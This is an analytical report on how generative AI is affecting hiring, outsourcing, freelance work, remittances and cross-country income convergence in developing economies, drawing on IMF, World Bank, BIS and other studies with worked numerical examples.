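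This design rules out many other causes, but not those that specifically affect exposed occupations. For example, a software company that hired too many programmers during the pandemic might later stop recruiting them while still looking for sales staff. The delay of more than a year after ChatGPT's release could reflect slow adoption by firms or some other cause that began in 2024.

The 10 per cent is a relative figure, which headlines tend to leave out. According to 林 (2026), in *IMF談亞洲徵才*, the IMF economist Divya Kirti presented the result in Bangkok by contrasting jobs such as programming with work that depends on relationships with partners and suppliers. If advertisements for the second kind of job rose from 100 to 111 while those for programmers stayed at 100, advertisements for programmers would be down 10 per cent relative to the others.

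The World Bank found a larger effect in South Asia. Its October 2025 report, *Jobs, AI, and Trade*, estimated that listings for the jobs AI was most likely to replace had fallen by about 20 per cent relative to those for other jobs since ChatGPT's release. The two results are not directly comparable because the World Bank singled out exposed jobs with low complementarity, while the IMF's exposed group also includes jobs that AI is more likely to help. One would therefore expect the IMF's figure to be smaller.

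Online advertisements also miss much of the labour market in poorer countries. 林 describes an Asian Development Bank study of about six million advertisements in six economies, including India and the Philippines. According to the study, such data over-represent formal, urban and digitally advanced employers. Farms and market stalls rarely advertise jobs online, but banks and software companies do, so the bias matters less for tracking office jobs.

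### Why the fall may have stopped

Lee reports that the gap in job advertisements appeared at about the time AI could do tasks that take a person an hour, and had not widened by the time AI could do tasks that take a day. The IMF concludes that AI is changing work more than eliminating it.

That conclusion may be premature. A model's ability to do a day's work affects hiring only after firms have reorganised around it, and only about 6 per cent of the firms in the data ask for AI skills. The advertisement data end in April 2026, so they cover little of the period in which such models have been available. The pause might mean that employers still need people in exposed jobs, or that they have made the easy cuts but not yet tried the harder ones.

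Firms that ask for AI skills have increased their hiring faster than others, but AI may not be the cause, since growing firms may be more willing to try new technology. Demand for new skills in general is lower in emerging markets, where one in twenty job advertisements lists at least one new skill, compared with one in ten in advanced economies, according to *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (Georgieva, 2026).

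Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, find that vacancies asking for AI skills offer higher wages, but that the spread of these skills is linked to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. They consider this a particular problem for young people. They advise governments to put education and retraining first where employers cannot find the new skills they want, and to give more weight to innovation and access to credit where workers have the skills but too few firms use them.

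### From fewer vacancies to fewer jobs

The fall in job advertisements is compatible with Georgieva's view that AI had not visibly affected the job market by October 2026, because each year's hiring replaces only a small part of the workforce.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in exposed jobs, 150 leave each year. Their employers used to replace all 150 but now replace 135, a cut of 10 per cent, so 985 people are left after one year. If exposed jobs make up a fifth of all jobs, total employment has fallen by 0.3 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary slow year. But if hiring stays at 135 and the same proportion of workers leaves each year, about 944 remain after five years, and the number eventually settles at 900. Employment can therefore keep falling for years after the gap in advertisements has stopped widening.

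Job seekers are affected first. In the IMF's Asian data, about 5 per cent of workers change occupation in a year, and Lee reports no visible movement towards less exposed occupations. Most people in exposed jobs have apparently stayed in them, while new graduates face fewer openings.

Evidence from the United States is more direct. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by around 13 per cent relative to less exposed workers of the same age. The estimate allows for conditions at each firm, so a bad year at companies that employ many young people doesn't alone explain the fall. Employers mainly employed fewer people rather than cutting pay, and did so mostly in jobs that AI tends to automate.

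Comparable figures by age are missing for most emerging economies, but their young workers have reason to worry. In upper-middle-income countries, 10.4 per cent of workers aged 16 to 35 are in jobs that lean towards automation, compared with 4.3 per cent of those aged 56 to 65. In richer countries with older populations, such as Japan, the number of people looking for work is shrinking, which might partly offset a fall in openings. Developing Asia needs 150 million new jobs over the next ten years, according to bangkokbiznews' *IMF ชี้ AI ทำให้ความต้องการจ้างงานลด 10%* (2026). The same percentage fall in hiring is therefore a bigger problem there.

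### Few workers, large exports

Counts of job advertisements treat every vacancy equally, but some office jobs matter far more to a country than their number suggests because they earn foreign currency. India's technology and outsourcing industry is the largest example. Nasscom, its trade association, estimated that the industry employed 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025, about 1 per cent of India's workers. The industry's exports were about $224 billion, more than a quarter of India's total exports.

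| | Indian technology and outsourcing | Philippine call centres and business services |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Year to March 2025 | 2024 |
| Revenue | $283 billion | $38 billion |
| Employees | 5.8 million | 1.82 million |
| Revenue per employee | about $49,000 | about $21,000 |

The Philippine figures come from IBPAP, the outsourcing industry's association, and cover back-office work such as accounting and medical records as well as call centres. The industry's revenue equals about 8 per cent of the country's GDP, and it employs under 4 per cent of the country's workers.

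A national exposure score counts workers who serve foreign clients in proportion to their number, so it leaves out the wider effects of losing those clients. Call-centre agents in Manila rent flats, eat out and take taxis, and much of this spending goes to people whose jobs AI can barely do. The agents' taxes and the dollars their employers bring in also support the rest of the economy.

Exported services also lack the protection that low digital preparedness can give local office work. A town hall in rural India may keep its clerks because its records are on paper. An American insurer that sends claims to Manila already has digital records, so it can adopt AI even if the Philippines' preparedness doesn't change.

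### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Such a loss would probably appear first on online marketplaces, where clients hire freelancers for single projects. Contracts are short, so clients can change their hiring within weeks, and the platform records every job. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betai and Chen, *Automation without Borders*, which used data from one of the largest of these marketplaces. Most of the demand there comes from high-income countries, and developing countries are the leading suppliers of workers.

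After ChatGPT's launch, the number of outsourced positions fell by an average of 39 per cent and the total value of contracts by 48 per cent. The falls were steepest for skills that AI is more likely to automate. A fairly small group of workers moved to more complex and better-paid tasks.

If both percentages describe the same contracts, the average value per position also fell by about 15 per cent, since 61 per cent of the positions and 52 per cent of the value remained (0.52 / 0.61 = 0.85). In that case, the better-paid work that some freelancers found did not make up for lower pay or smaller projects elsewhere.

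These effects are very large, but they may not hold for outsourcing in general. Freelance platforms grew quickly during the pandemic, so some decline afterwards was likely with or without AI. Clients who find a good freelancer may also hire that person directly, which would appear in the platform's data as lost work. A client can stop using a freelance translator immediately, whereas a bank that outsources customer service to a Philippine firm has a contract for several years, staff trained on its products and regulators to satisfy.

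Other studies make it harder to attribute the whole fall to the end of the pandemic. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that postings for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to postings for work that relies more on manual skills. Demand for image creation also fell after AI companies released image generators. A general slump would not be concentrated in these skills. Teutloff and co-authors found that demand rose only in work that complements AI or has little exposure to it. On this evidence, AI caused a substantial part of the 39 per cent fall, though probably not all of it.

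### When AI can finish the whole project

These losses came when AI could complete hardly any freelance projects by itself. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mantas Mazeika and co-authors in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Clients had presumably been using chatbots to do small writing or coding jobs themselves, or hiring one freelancer who used AI where they once needed two.

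Agents have since improved greatly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

Whether this replaces freelancers depends on their fees. Consider a client who tries AI first and hires a freelancer only if it fails. Let the attempt cost $50, including the time to check the result. With a success rate *p* and a freelancer's fee *F*, the expected cost is

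$$50 + (1 - p)\,F$$

| Freelancer's fee | AI first, 2.5% success | AI first, 41.3% success |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $538 | $344 |
| $100 | $148 | $109 |

At the 2025 success rate, trying AI first costs more than going straight to either freelancer. At the 2026 rate, the client saves $156 by trying AI before the $500 freelancer but loses $9 by trying it before the $100 one. The $100 freelancer loses this advantage once AI succeeds more than half the time, or sooner if checking the AI's work costs less. Low pay therefore gives freelancers in poorer countries some temporary protection, but only if their rates stay low.

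The index covers self-contained projects that end in a finished product. Much of what Indian and Philippine firms sell is ongoing service, such as keeping a bank's old software running or calming angry customers. A high score shows that agents can replace many one-off commissions, but it is much weaker evidence about contracts in which the client pays a firm to take responsibility for a service year after year.

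### What has slowed hiring in India

The outsourcing industries were still growing in the figures above. In the Philippines, revenue and employment both rose by about 7 per cent in 2024, so there was no sign that firms were handling more work with the same staff. India's industry added 290,000 workers in the year to March 2023, 60,000 the next year and 126,000 the year after.

Factors other than AI could explain the sharp drop in Indian hiring that followed ChatGPT's release. Indian firms had recruited very heavily during the pandemic, when companies everywhere were moving their business online. Interest rates then rose in the United States and Europe, and clients postponed projects. Some multinationals also set up their own offices in India instead of paying an outsourcing firm, which moves jobs between employers but keeps them in the country. Hiring picked up again in the year to March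 2025, while AI was improving.

Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its staff. Its chief executive denied that AI had made the jobs unnecessary and blamed a mismatch of skills. Companies can have reasons to overstate AI's role, but they also have reasons to understate it, since a firm that sells programmers' time does not want clients to think they need less of it.

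An early sign of an effect from AI would be revenue growing faster than employment. In the year to March 2025, Indian revenue grew by about 5 per cent and the workforce by about 2 per cent. This is consistent with AI raising output per worker, but higher prices, more valuable projects or fewer idle staff would produce the same gap.

All these figures end before October 2025, when the best agent still failed on more than 97 per cent of the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index*. They show that chatbots and coding assistants did not stop the industries from growing, but they cannot show how the industries will be affected by agents sixteen times as successful as the best one in October 2025.

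### The white-collar bypass

India and the Philippines have office jobs that they could lose, but many poorer countries have hardly any. Gmyrek and colleagues fear a white-collar bypass, in which these poorer countries gain far fewer such jobs than rich countries once did, or none at all.

The argument is modelled on premature deindustrialisation, a pattern the economist Dani Rodrik described in manufacturing. As countries grow richer, the share of workers in manufacturing usually rises to a peak, then falls as people move into services. Rodrik found that countries which industrialised later reached a lower peak, at a lower income. The share peaked at about 45 per cent in Britain, before the First World War, compared with about 16 per cent in Brazil and about 13 per cent in India.

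To test for a shift over time, he compared countries with the same income and population in different decades:

$$m_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln N_{it} + \beta_2 (\ln N_{it})^2 + \beta_3 \ln y_{it} + \beta_4 (\ln y_{it})^2 + \gamma_i + \varphi_T + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *m<sub>it</sub>* is manufacturing's share in country *i* and year *t*, *N<sub>it</sub>* is population and *y<sub>it</sub>* is income per person. The squared income term lets the share rise and then fall as income grows. *γ<sub>i</sub>* captures lasting differences between countries, and *φ<sub>T</sub>* captures effects common to all countries in a decade. The decade terms became more negative over time, so a country had a smaller manufacturing share in the 1990s than a similar country at the same income had in the 1960s.

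Rodrik's explanation is that machines reduced the number of workers factories needed, and trade spread the effect. When more efficient producers abroad pushed down the world price of manufactured goods, factories in poorer countries had to match it or close, even if they had not automated.

AI could do something similar to office work. Suppose a clerk in a poor country processes 1,000 forms a month for $300, or 30 cents a form, while AI and a supervisor would cost 40 cents a form. A bank would hire the clerk, but AI would become cheaper if the clerk's wage rose above $400 a month, so the price of AI limits clerical pay. If AI's cost falls to 20 cents a form, the bank opens its next branch without clerks. Surveys of displaced workers would miss these lost openings because nobody was laid off.

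Such a change would close a route into paid work for women and hurt young people. Entry-level office jobs have traditionally led to better ones for young workers, who already struggle to find work in many developing countries. Governments of poorer countries would also lose taxpayers whose income is easy to record.

The comparison with factories has limits. Manufacturing employed millions of people with little schooling, while most office jobs require at least secondary education, so office jobs were unlikely to employ as large a share of the workforce in the poorest countries. Many clerks also work for governments, schools and hospitals, which face no foreign competition and may have political reasons to keep hiring. And clerical work is less digital than it sounds. In the skills surveys that Gmyrek and colleagues used, the most exposed jobs involved less computer use and more manual work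 than jobs one exposure gradient below, probably because clerks handle documents and help to organise events.

So far the bypass is a prediction. Rodrik had decades of data, but AI has been able to do much office work for only a few years. To confirm the prediction with a test like his, researchers would need to show that countries reaching a given income in the 2030s have fewer office workers than earlier countries had at that income, after allowing for ordinary computerisation, which was already reducing clerical work before generative AI.

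### New service jobs from cheaper expertise

The main reply to the bypass argument is that poor countries have a large unmet need for services. Most small firms have no accountant, and many villages have no doctor or lawyer. If AI lets people with moderate training do part of an expert's work, more customers could afford the service and more people could earn a living providing it.

The number of jobs depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. In a hypothetical town, a bookkeeper can serve 10 shops and charges each $40 a month. Twenty shops pay for the service, which supports two bookkeepers. With AI, each bookkeeper can serve 40 shops and earn the same income by charging $10. The town then needs five bookkeepers if 200 shops sign up, but only one and a half if 60 do. Employment rises only if the number of customers more than quadruples, to above 80.

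That much growth is more plausible where almost nobody has a bookkeeper than in a rich country where every firm already has one. But the example assumes that shops still want a person to run the software for them. If a shopkeeper can photograph receipts and let an AI app keep the accounts, the shop benefits without creating a job. People may prefer to pay someone who is accountable for the result when mistakes have serious consequences, as in tax disputes or medical care.

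The evidence only partly supports the argument that AI could create new jobs. The trials show that AI can bring less experienced people's work closer to the standard of experts on some tasks, but none measured whether this created jobs. On the freelance marketplace, where market forces have had time to take effect, few people moved up to more valuable tasks and many more lost work. But those freelancers served foreign clients who already bought such services, while the argument for new jobs depends mainly on local customers who do not buy them yet.

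Both sides could be partly right. A country might have fewer typists and data entry clerks than a country at its income level would once have had, and more health workers and advisers who use AI. But the people who would have become typists or clerks may not be qualified to be health workers or advisers.

### Wages sent home

Countries with few office workers and small service exports can still be affected by AI abroad through remittances, the money that migrants send home. Murugan and colleagues examined this channel by linking each country's AI exposure to that of the countries where its migrants work.

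Tajikistan is Murugan and colleagues' clearest example. It received $6.8 billion in remittances in 2024, equal to 47.9 per cent of its GDP, and about 79 per cent of the money comes from Russia. Its own exposure score is 0.222, higher than that of only about a fifth of countries. Russia scores 0.298 and Germany, another source of remittances, 0.333. Accounting for remittances raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300, which would place it higher than about three-quarters of countries.

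That result is close to a simple average of exposure in the source countries, weighted by how much of the money each one sends:

$$R_i = \sum_k s_{ik}\, n_k$$

Here *s<sub>ik</sub>* is the share of country *i*'s remittances that comes from country *k*, and *n<sub>k</sub>* is the exposure of country *k*. Russia contributes 0.79 × 0.298 = 0.235. If the other sources have an average exposure of 0.31, they add 0.21 × 0.31 = 0.065, for a total of 0.300.

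This average covers only remittances, but Tajik families also live on what they earn at home. Remittances equal 47.9 per cent of GDP and are not included in it, so they make up 0.479 / 1.479, or about 32 per cent, of the two combined. Weighting the scores for domestic income and remittances by these shares gives 0.68 × 0.222 + 0.32 × 0.300 = 0.247, about the same as Thailand's own score. On this calculation, remittances raise Tajikistan's exposure by 0.025, about a third of the 0.078 increase given by the remittance average alone.

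The pattern extends beyond Tajikistan. Of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10 per cent of GDP, 18 have higher exposure once Murugan and colleagues include this channel. That is partly because people migrate to richer countries, which have more office jobs.

Migrants rarely have the average job in the country where they work. Russia's AI exposure score reflects its accountants and engineers, while many Tajiks there work on building sites, which AI affects little. Remittances could rise if AI raised incomes in Russian offices and people spent the money on new flats. They would fall if AI pushed Russian office workers into competing for manual jobs, or if a wider slump stopped construction. A more reliable measure would combine the exposure of the jobs migrants do with the risk of a downturn in the host country.

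Data on remittances between pairs of countries are also weak. The World Bank estimates these flows largely from the number of migrants in each country, and its latest estimates are for 2021. They cover $2.9 billion of remittances to Tajikistan, less than half of what it received in 2024. The war in Ukraine has since changed Russia's economy and its treatment of migrants. Murugan and colleagues measure how far a country depends on economies more exposed to AI. They do not find that AI has reduced remittances so far.

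## Models of the income gap between countries

Economists use models to estimate how much richer AI will make a country, which trials at individual companies cannot measure. The models add up productivity gains across the economy and include their effects on investment and trade. In most of them, rich countries gain more than poor ones over the next decade. The estimates vary on how much more, and on how much the difference would shrink with better preparedness.

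### Equal exposure, unequal savings

In the simplest model, a country's saving from AI is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{saving} = E \times U \times c$$

*E* is the share of costs that goes on exposed tasks, *U* is the share of those tasks for which firms use AI, and *c* is the share of a task's cost that AI saves. Suppose that *E* is 30 per cent and *c* is 25 per cent in two countries, but firms use AI for 60 per cent of exposed tasks in one and 15 per cent in the other:

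- High use: 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 4.5 per cent of costs
- Low use: 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 1.1 per cent of costs

With equal exposure, the first country saves four times as much as the second. If both used AI for 60 per cent of exposed tasks, they would save the same. But poorer countries are usually less exposed too. If exposed tasks made up only 15 per cent of costs in the second country, it would save about 2.3 per cent even if it used AI for 60 per cent of them.

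A fourfold difference in savings changes relative incomes only slightly. With the same workers and machines, the first country can now produce 4.7 per cent more and the second 1.1 per cent more. If the first was 4 times as rich before, it is now 4.14 times as rich. If the poorer country grew two percentage points a year faster, the ratio would fall from 4 to about 3.3 in a decade without AI and to 3.4 with it, so in this example AI slows convergence but does not reverse it.

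The size of the savings is very uncertain, even for the United States. The IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
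| Saving in labour costs per task | 27% | 40% |
| Product of the three | 1.2% | 12% |
| Estimated productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The final estimates are a little over half of the products because labour is only part of firms' costs. The estimates differ by a factor of ten, which is more than any difference between countries in the models below, so the ranking of countries is more reliable than the size of the gains.

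### Exposure, preparedness and access

Cerutti and colleagues replace the share of tasks for which firms use AI with two other inputs. One is preparedness, measured by the AIPI. The other is access to advanced chips, data centres and data. Relative to the United States, the productivity gain of region *i* is

$$\Delta TFP_i = \frac{P_i \times E_i}{P_{US} \times E_{US}} \times A_i \times \Delta TFP_{US}$$

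*P* is preparedness, *E* is exposure and *A* is access, which equals 1 everywhere in the main scenario. The economists assume an American gain over ten years of 1.5 per cent in a low case and 4.3 per cent in a high case. They then enter each region's gain into the IMF's model of the world economy, in which firms invest, governments and central banks react, and regions trade.

| Region | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Low case |
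|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The low-income group contains only eight countries, including Nigeria and Bangladesh. Many of the poorest countries are in the last row, where the economists reused the low-income group's scores.

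The American gain is twice that of the low-income group, but the ratio of their incomes rises by only 2.6 per cent (1.054 / 1.027). If Americans were 20 times as rich at the start, they would be about 20.5 times as rich after ten years.

In the model, AI makes services such as education and health care cheaper in rich countries, and the dollar loses some of its real value against poorer countries' currencies. The income gap would therefore widen less at market exchange rates than in the GDP figures. The weaker dollar would also help American exporters compete.

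Restricted access to technology has a larger effect. In another scenario, a shortage of advanced chips and other technology halves the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. Their GDP gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the US gain becomes more than three times the gain in low-income countries. Emerging economies lose more than low-income ones because they are better able to use the technology.

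The model has no explicit unemployment, so it cannot show what happens if displaced clerks fail to find other work. It also has no foreign ownership, so no AI profits flow between countries.

### What equal preparedness would change

In the most favourable scenario modelled by Cerutti and colleagues, each emerging or low-income country becomes as prepared as the best-prepared country in its own group. For low-income countries, this raises the preparedness score from 0.38 to 0.48, about a quarter of the way to the American score of 0.77. The gap in GDP gains narrows, but much of it remains. The study did not test what would happen if all countries were equally prepared.

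Their formula gives a rough answer for full equality. Weighting the exposure of each part of the economy by its share of GDP gives an average of about 0.66 for the United States and 0.39 for low-income countries. In the high case, the productivity gains are then:

| Preparedness of low-income countries | Their productivity gain | Compared with the American gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (now) | 1.3% | 29% |
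| 0.48 (best in their group) | 1.6% | 37% |
| 0.77 (equal to the United States) | 2.5% | 59% |

If low-income countries were as prepared as the United States, their gain would double but still be well below the American gain, because they have fewer exposed jobs. Preparedness is the larger obstacle in this formula, since matching American exposure alone would bring them to only 49 per cent of the American gain.

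Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) find that preparedness has a stronger effect. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Giulio Cornelli and co-authors that covers 70 countries. The model assumes that AI raises American productivity by 0.5 per cent a year for a decade. If gaps in preparedness persist, GDP rises by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging and developing ones. If every country halves its preparedness gap with the United States, the difference falls below 1 percentage point.

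The two models differ partly because the BIS scenario closes more of the gap and partly because they measure exposure differently. Cornelli and co-authors apply American exposure scores to each industry everywhere, so a bank in Nairobi gets the same score as one in New York. The IMF economists use each region's own mix of occupations within an industry. They give non-traded activities such as retail, health care and education an exposure of 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. Smaller differences in exposure therefore remain in the BIS model once preparedness improves, and the model probably overstates what preparedness alone can do in the near term.

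Over a longer period, the BIS result could be more accurate. Both models treat exposure as fixed, but it can rise when tasks change within occupations, as the skills surveys showed. If better infrastructure and training led offices in Ghana to work more like those in Belgium, exposure would rise along with preparedness.

Cerutti and colleagues also make the convenient assumption that a country with half the AIPI score gets half the benefit from each exposed job. They did not estimate this relationship, and the usage data give reason to doubt it, since Rwanda is unusually well prepared for its income but has a low rate of AI use.

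### Early signs in growth data

Economists at the BIS have also looked for the effect of preparedness in actual growth. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, compared 16 industries in 56 economies. If AI was raising growth, they reasoned, exposed industries such as finance should have pulled ahead of less exposed ones such as farming by more in well-prepared countries. Their equation is

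$$g_{cj} = \beta\,(P_c \times E_j) + \gamma\, s_{cj} + \lambda_j + \tau_c + \varepsilon_{cj}$$

Here *g<sub>cj</sub>* is the growth of industry *j* in country *c* from 2022 to 2023, *P<sub>c</sub>* is the country's AIPI score in standard deviations, *E<sub>j</sub>* is the industry's exposure in the United States and *s<sub>cj</sub>* is the industry's earlier share of the country's economy. *λ<sub>j</sub>* removes whatever affected industry *j* in every country, and *τ<sub>c</sub>* removes whatever affected all industries in country *c*.

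The estimate of *β* is about 2.9. Exposure is 5.695 for an industry near the bottom of the range and 6.351 for one near the top. One extra standard deviation of preparedness is therefore associated with a growth advantage of 2.9 × (6.351 − 5.695) = 1.9 percentage points for the more exposed industry.

The economists then calculated how much the same increase in preparedness would raise growth in each country, given its mix of industries. According to their summary, *Who benefits from generative AI*, growth would rise by 0.6 percentage points in the average advanced economy and 0.45 points in the average emerging one, both relative to the country with the smallest gain. The difference comes from the countries' mixes of industries. The BIS counts Singapore and Hong Kong as emerging, and their large financial sectors raise that group's average.

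An effect of nearly 2 points seems too large for AI in 2023, when many firms were only starting to try chatbots. Rising interest rates and the recovery from the pandemic could have affected finance and education differently in rich and poor countries. The comparison controls for industrial robots but not for these events. *AI and the global economy*, a later BIS paper (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), reports that countries with higher preparedness in 2023 had faster productivity growth over the next two years. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but prepared countries have many other advantages.

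### Robots that replace labour

In an earlier IMF model, firms in rich countries automate more only because their workers cost more, and preparedness plays no part. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models a rich and a poor region with the same technology, which it calls robots but which includes AI software. The rich region is more productive overall, has 15 times the income per person and pays higher wages.

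The result depends on how easily firms can swap workers for robots, a quantity economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. The rich region's lead in robots per worker is its lead in wages raised to the power σ:

$$\frac{Z_A / L_A}{Z_D / L_D} = \left(\frac{w_A}{w_D}\right)^{\sigma}$$

In the advanced region (*A*) and the developing region (*D*), *Z* is the number of robots, *L* the number of workers and *w* the wage. Suppose wages are ten times as high in *A* as in *D*.

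| σ | Robots per worker, advanced relative to developing | Spending on robots relative to wages, advanced relative to developing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | Equal |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 100 times |

When σ is 1, robots are equally important to both economies, so both gain the same percentage when robots improve. When σ is 3, the developing region has hardly any robots to improve. Alonso and colleagues doubled the productivity of robots in their model. With σ at 3, the advanced region's GDP per person eventually rose by 39 per cent, much more than the developing region's. In a version of the model where robots replace only unskilled workers, the advanced region gained 23 per cent and the two regions diverged less. Data on factory robots suggest that σ is about 1.5 to 3, though the economists call this a rough estimate.

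The poor region can also lose income for a time, because investors move money to where robots yield the highest returns. When σ is 3, capital flows from the poor region to the rich one, and the poor region's GDP and wages fall before they recover. The poor region's savers later receive interest from abroad, which lets the region consume more than it produces. Blocking the outflow would prevent most of the early loss but also give up most of the later gain. The model has one household per region, so it does not show how much people who depend on wages and have no savings could lose.

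In a third version, the loss can be permanent. The poor region specialises in a good that takes a lot of unskilled labour. Robots make that good cheaper, so the region's exports buy fewer imports (a fall in its terms of trade).

It is doubtful that this applies to generative AI, because it overlaps more with office work than with sewing or harvesting. Alonso and colleagues note that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price effect would reverse. A country that exports clothes or coffee could then buy more software and financial services with the same exports. India and the Philippines would be worse off, because they export the office work whose price would fall.

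### Gains and losses through trade

A country can benefit from AI without using it, if its suppliers abroad use it and cut their prices. If a country spends 10 per cent of its income on imported services such as software and insurance, and their price falls by 20 per cent, its people can buy the same services and have 2 per cent of their income left over. But a country that earns 10 per cent of its income from exporting such services loses 2 per cent of its income from the same price fall, unless its own firms have also cut their costs.

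*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) builds both effects into a model of the OECD and G20 economies. It estimates that AI will raise annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points over the next decade, depending on the country. Compounded over ten years, that is a gain of 1 per cent for the country that benefits least and almost 10 per cent for the one that benefits most. In the central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did.

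These differences depend mainly on how many firms adopt AI. Countries that rely on AI gains made abroad get cheaper imports but lose customers to competitors that use AI, so their overall gain is moderate. Better adoption would close much of the gap with the United States in predicted labour productivity gains. Filippucci and colleagues also find that lagging countries could gain significantly by learning from trading partners that adopted AI earlier. Their results are much rougher for countries outside the OECD and G20, so the model is least informative about the poorest countries.

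AI could also make trade cheaper, for example by translating contracts or filling in customs forms. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) include this effect in a model for the World Trade Organization (WTO), with four scenarios for the extent to which less-prepared economies catch up. The WTO (2026) expects that AI could increase world trade by nearly 40 per cent and world GDP by 12 to 13 per cent by 2040. In the IMF's high case, world GDP rises by only about 4 per cent, over a shorter period.

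So far, the clearest effect of AI on trade has come from building it. Aldasoro and colleagues find that Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have had large gains in their terms of trade, because the prices of their chips and other AI hardware rose faster than those of their imports. An emerging economy such as Malaysia can therefore gain from AI well before its own offices become more productive. Countries that import this equipment have paid more for it, which raises costs for poor countries trying to build digital infrastructure.

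### Cheap labour, export prices and profits

In 2021, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made a broader argument for divergence. They expect AI to weaken poor countries' advantage in labour costs, worsen their terms of trade and concentrate profits in the countries that own the technology.

The first of these losses could happen even if AI worked equally well everywhere. Suppose a customer-service agent costs $40,000 a year in Ohio and $10,000 in Manila. An American company saves $30,000 for each job it moves, which easily pays for managing a supplier abroad. If AI does 80 per cent of the work in both places at the same cost, the remaining labour costs $8,000 in Ohio and $2,000 in Manila. Moving a job now saves only $6,000, so the company may keep the work at home.

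Many countries have escaped poverty by selling work that richer countries found too expensive to do themselves. Exports brought in foreign currency, and firms learned to make more valuable products. None of the models above includes this learning through exporting. Alonso and colleagues point out this omission in their own model, which could therefore understate the damage from losing export industries.

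AI's effect on a country's terms of trade depends on what the country exports. AI could lower the price of office services, which India and the Philippines export, or reduce demand for raw materials if it helps factories waste less. But building data centres requires minerals, and developing countries produce several of the essential ones. The terms of trade could therefore improve for a copper exporter and worsen for a country that exports call-centre services.

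Profits are already concentrated. AI firms' share of US stock market value rose from 24 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2025, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. In Korea, five firms earned 43 per cent of export revenue in early 2026, up from 27 per cent two years earlier. Governments can tax such profits to help people in their own countries who lose work, but Alonso and colleagues consider large transfers between countries much less plausible.

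### The case for catch-up

The World Bank hopes that AI could fit a century of development into a decade, mainly because it could provide cheap expertise where experts are scarce.

For example, if the number of doctors per person in Sub-Saharan Africa grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take 87 years to reach today's OECD average. Training doctors takes years and many emigrate, but a health worker with a phone could consult an AI model immediately. The World Bank sees similar possibilities in schools, courts and advice to farmers, if governments supply the power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

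The production formula of Alonso and colleagues shows how large the gains could be. In their version with two kinds of workers, 2 per cent of workers in the poor region are skilled, compared with 30 per cent in the rich one. Leaving robots aside, output is

$$Y = A\,K^{0.35}\,S^{0.30}\,L^{0.35}$$

where *K* is capital, *S* is skilled labour and *L* is unskilled labour. Suppose that AI enables one in every hundred unskilled workers to do skilled work. Skilled labour then grows by almost half in the poor region (from 2 to 2.98 per cent of workers) but by only 2 per cent in the rich one (from 30 to 30.7). With capital unchanged, output rises by 12 per cent in the poor region and 0.3 per cent in the rich one.

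This result is probably too optimistic, because the formula makes skill extremely valuable where it is rare. Many graduates in poor countries struggle to find suitable work, so a lack of skill cannot be the only thing holding output down. But the example shows why the IMF's formula could miss an important benefit. It ties each country's gain to the exposed jobs that already exist, so it leaves out any gain from AI doing a doctor's work in a place that has no doctors.

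Late adopters also avoid the cost of inventing the technology. Companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. DeepSeek built an advanced model at much lower cost than its rivals. Cerutti and colleagues take this as a sign that countries without the best chips could still leap ahead, and they draw a comparison with M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment service, which reached people who had never lived near a bank branch.

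Falling AI prices help low-wage countries in particular. In the earlier form-processing example, the low-wage firm would have lost $1.50 a form by switching to software that cost $4 a form. If the software cost $1, the firm would save $1.50. AI then becomes worth using in places where it used to cost more than a worker, although the workers it replaces may be worse off.

Early employment data also provide some support. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced far more work in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the most exposed industries.

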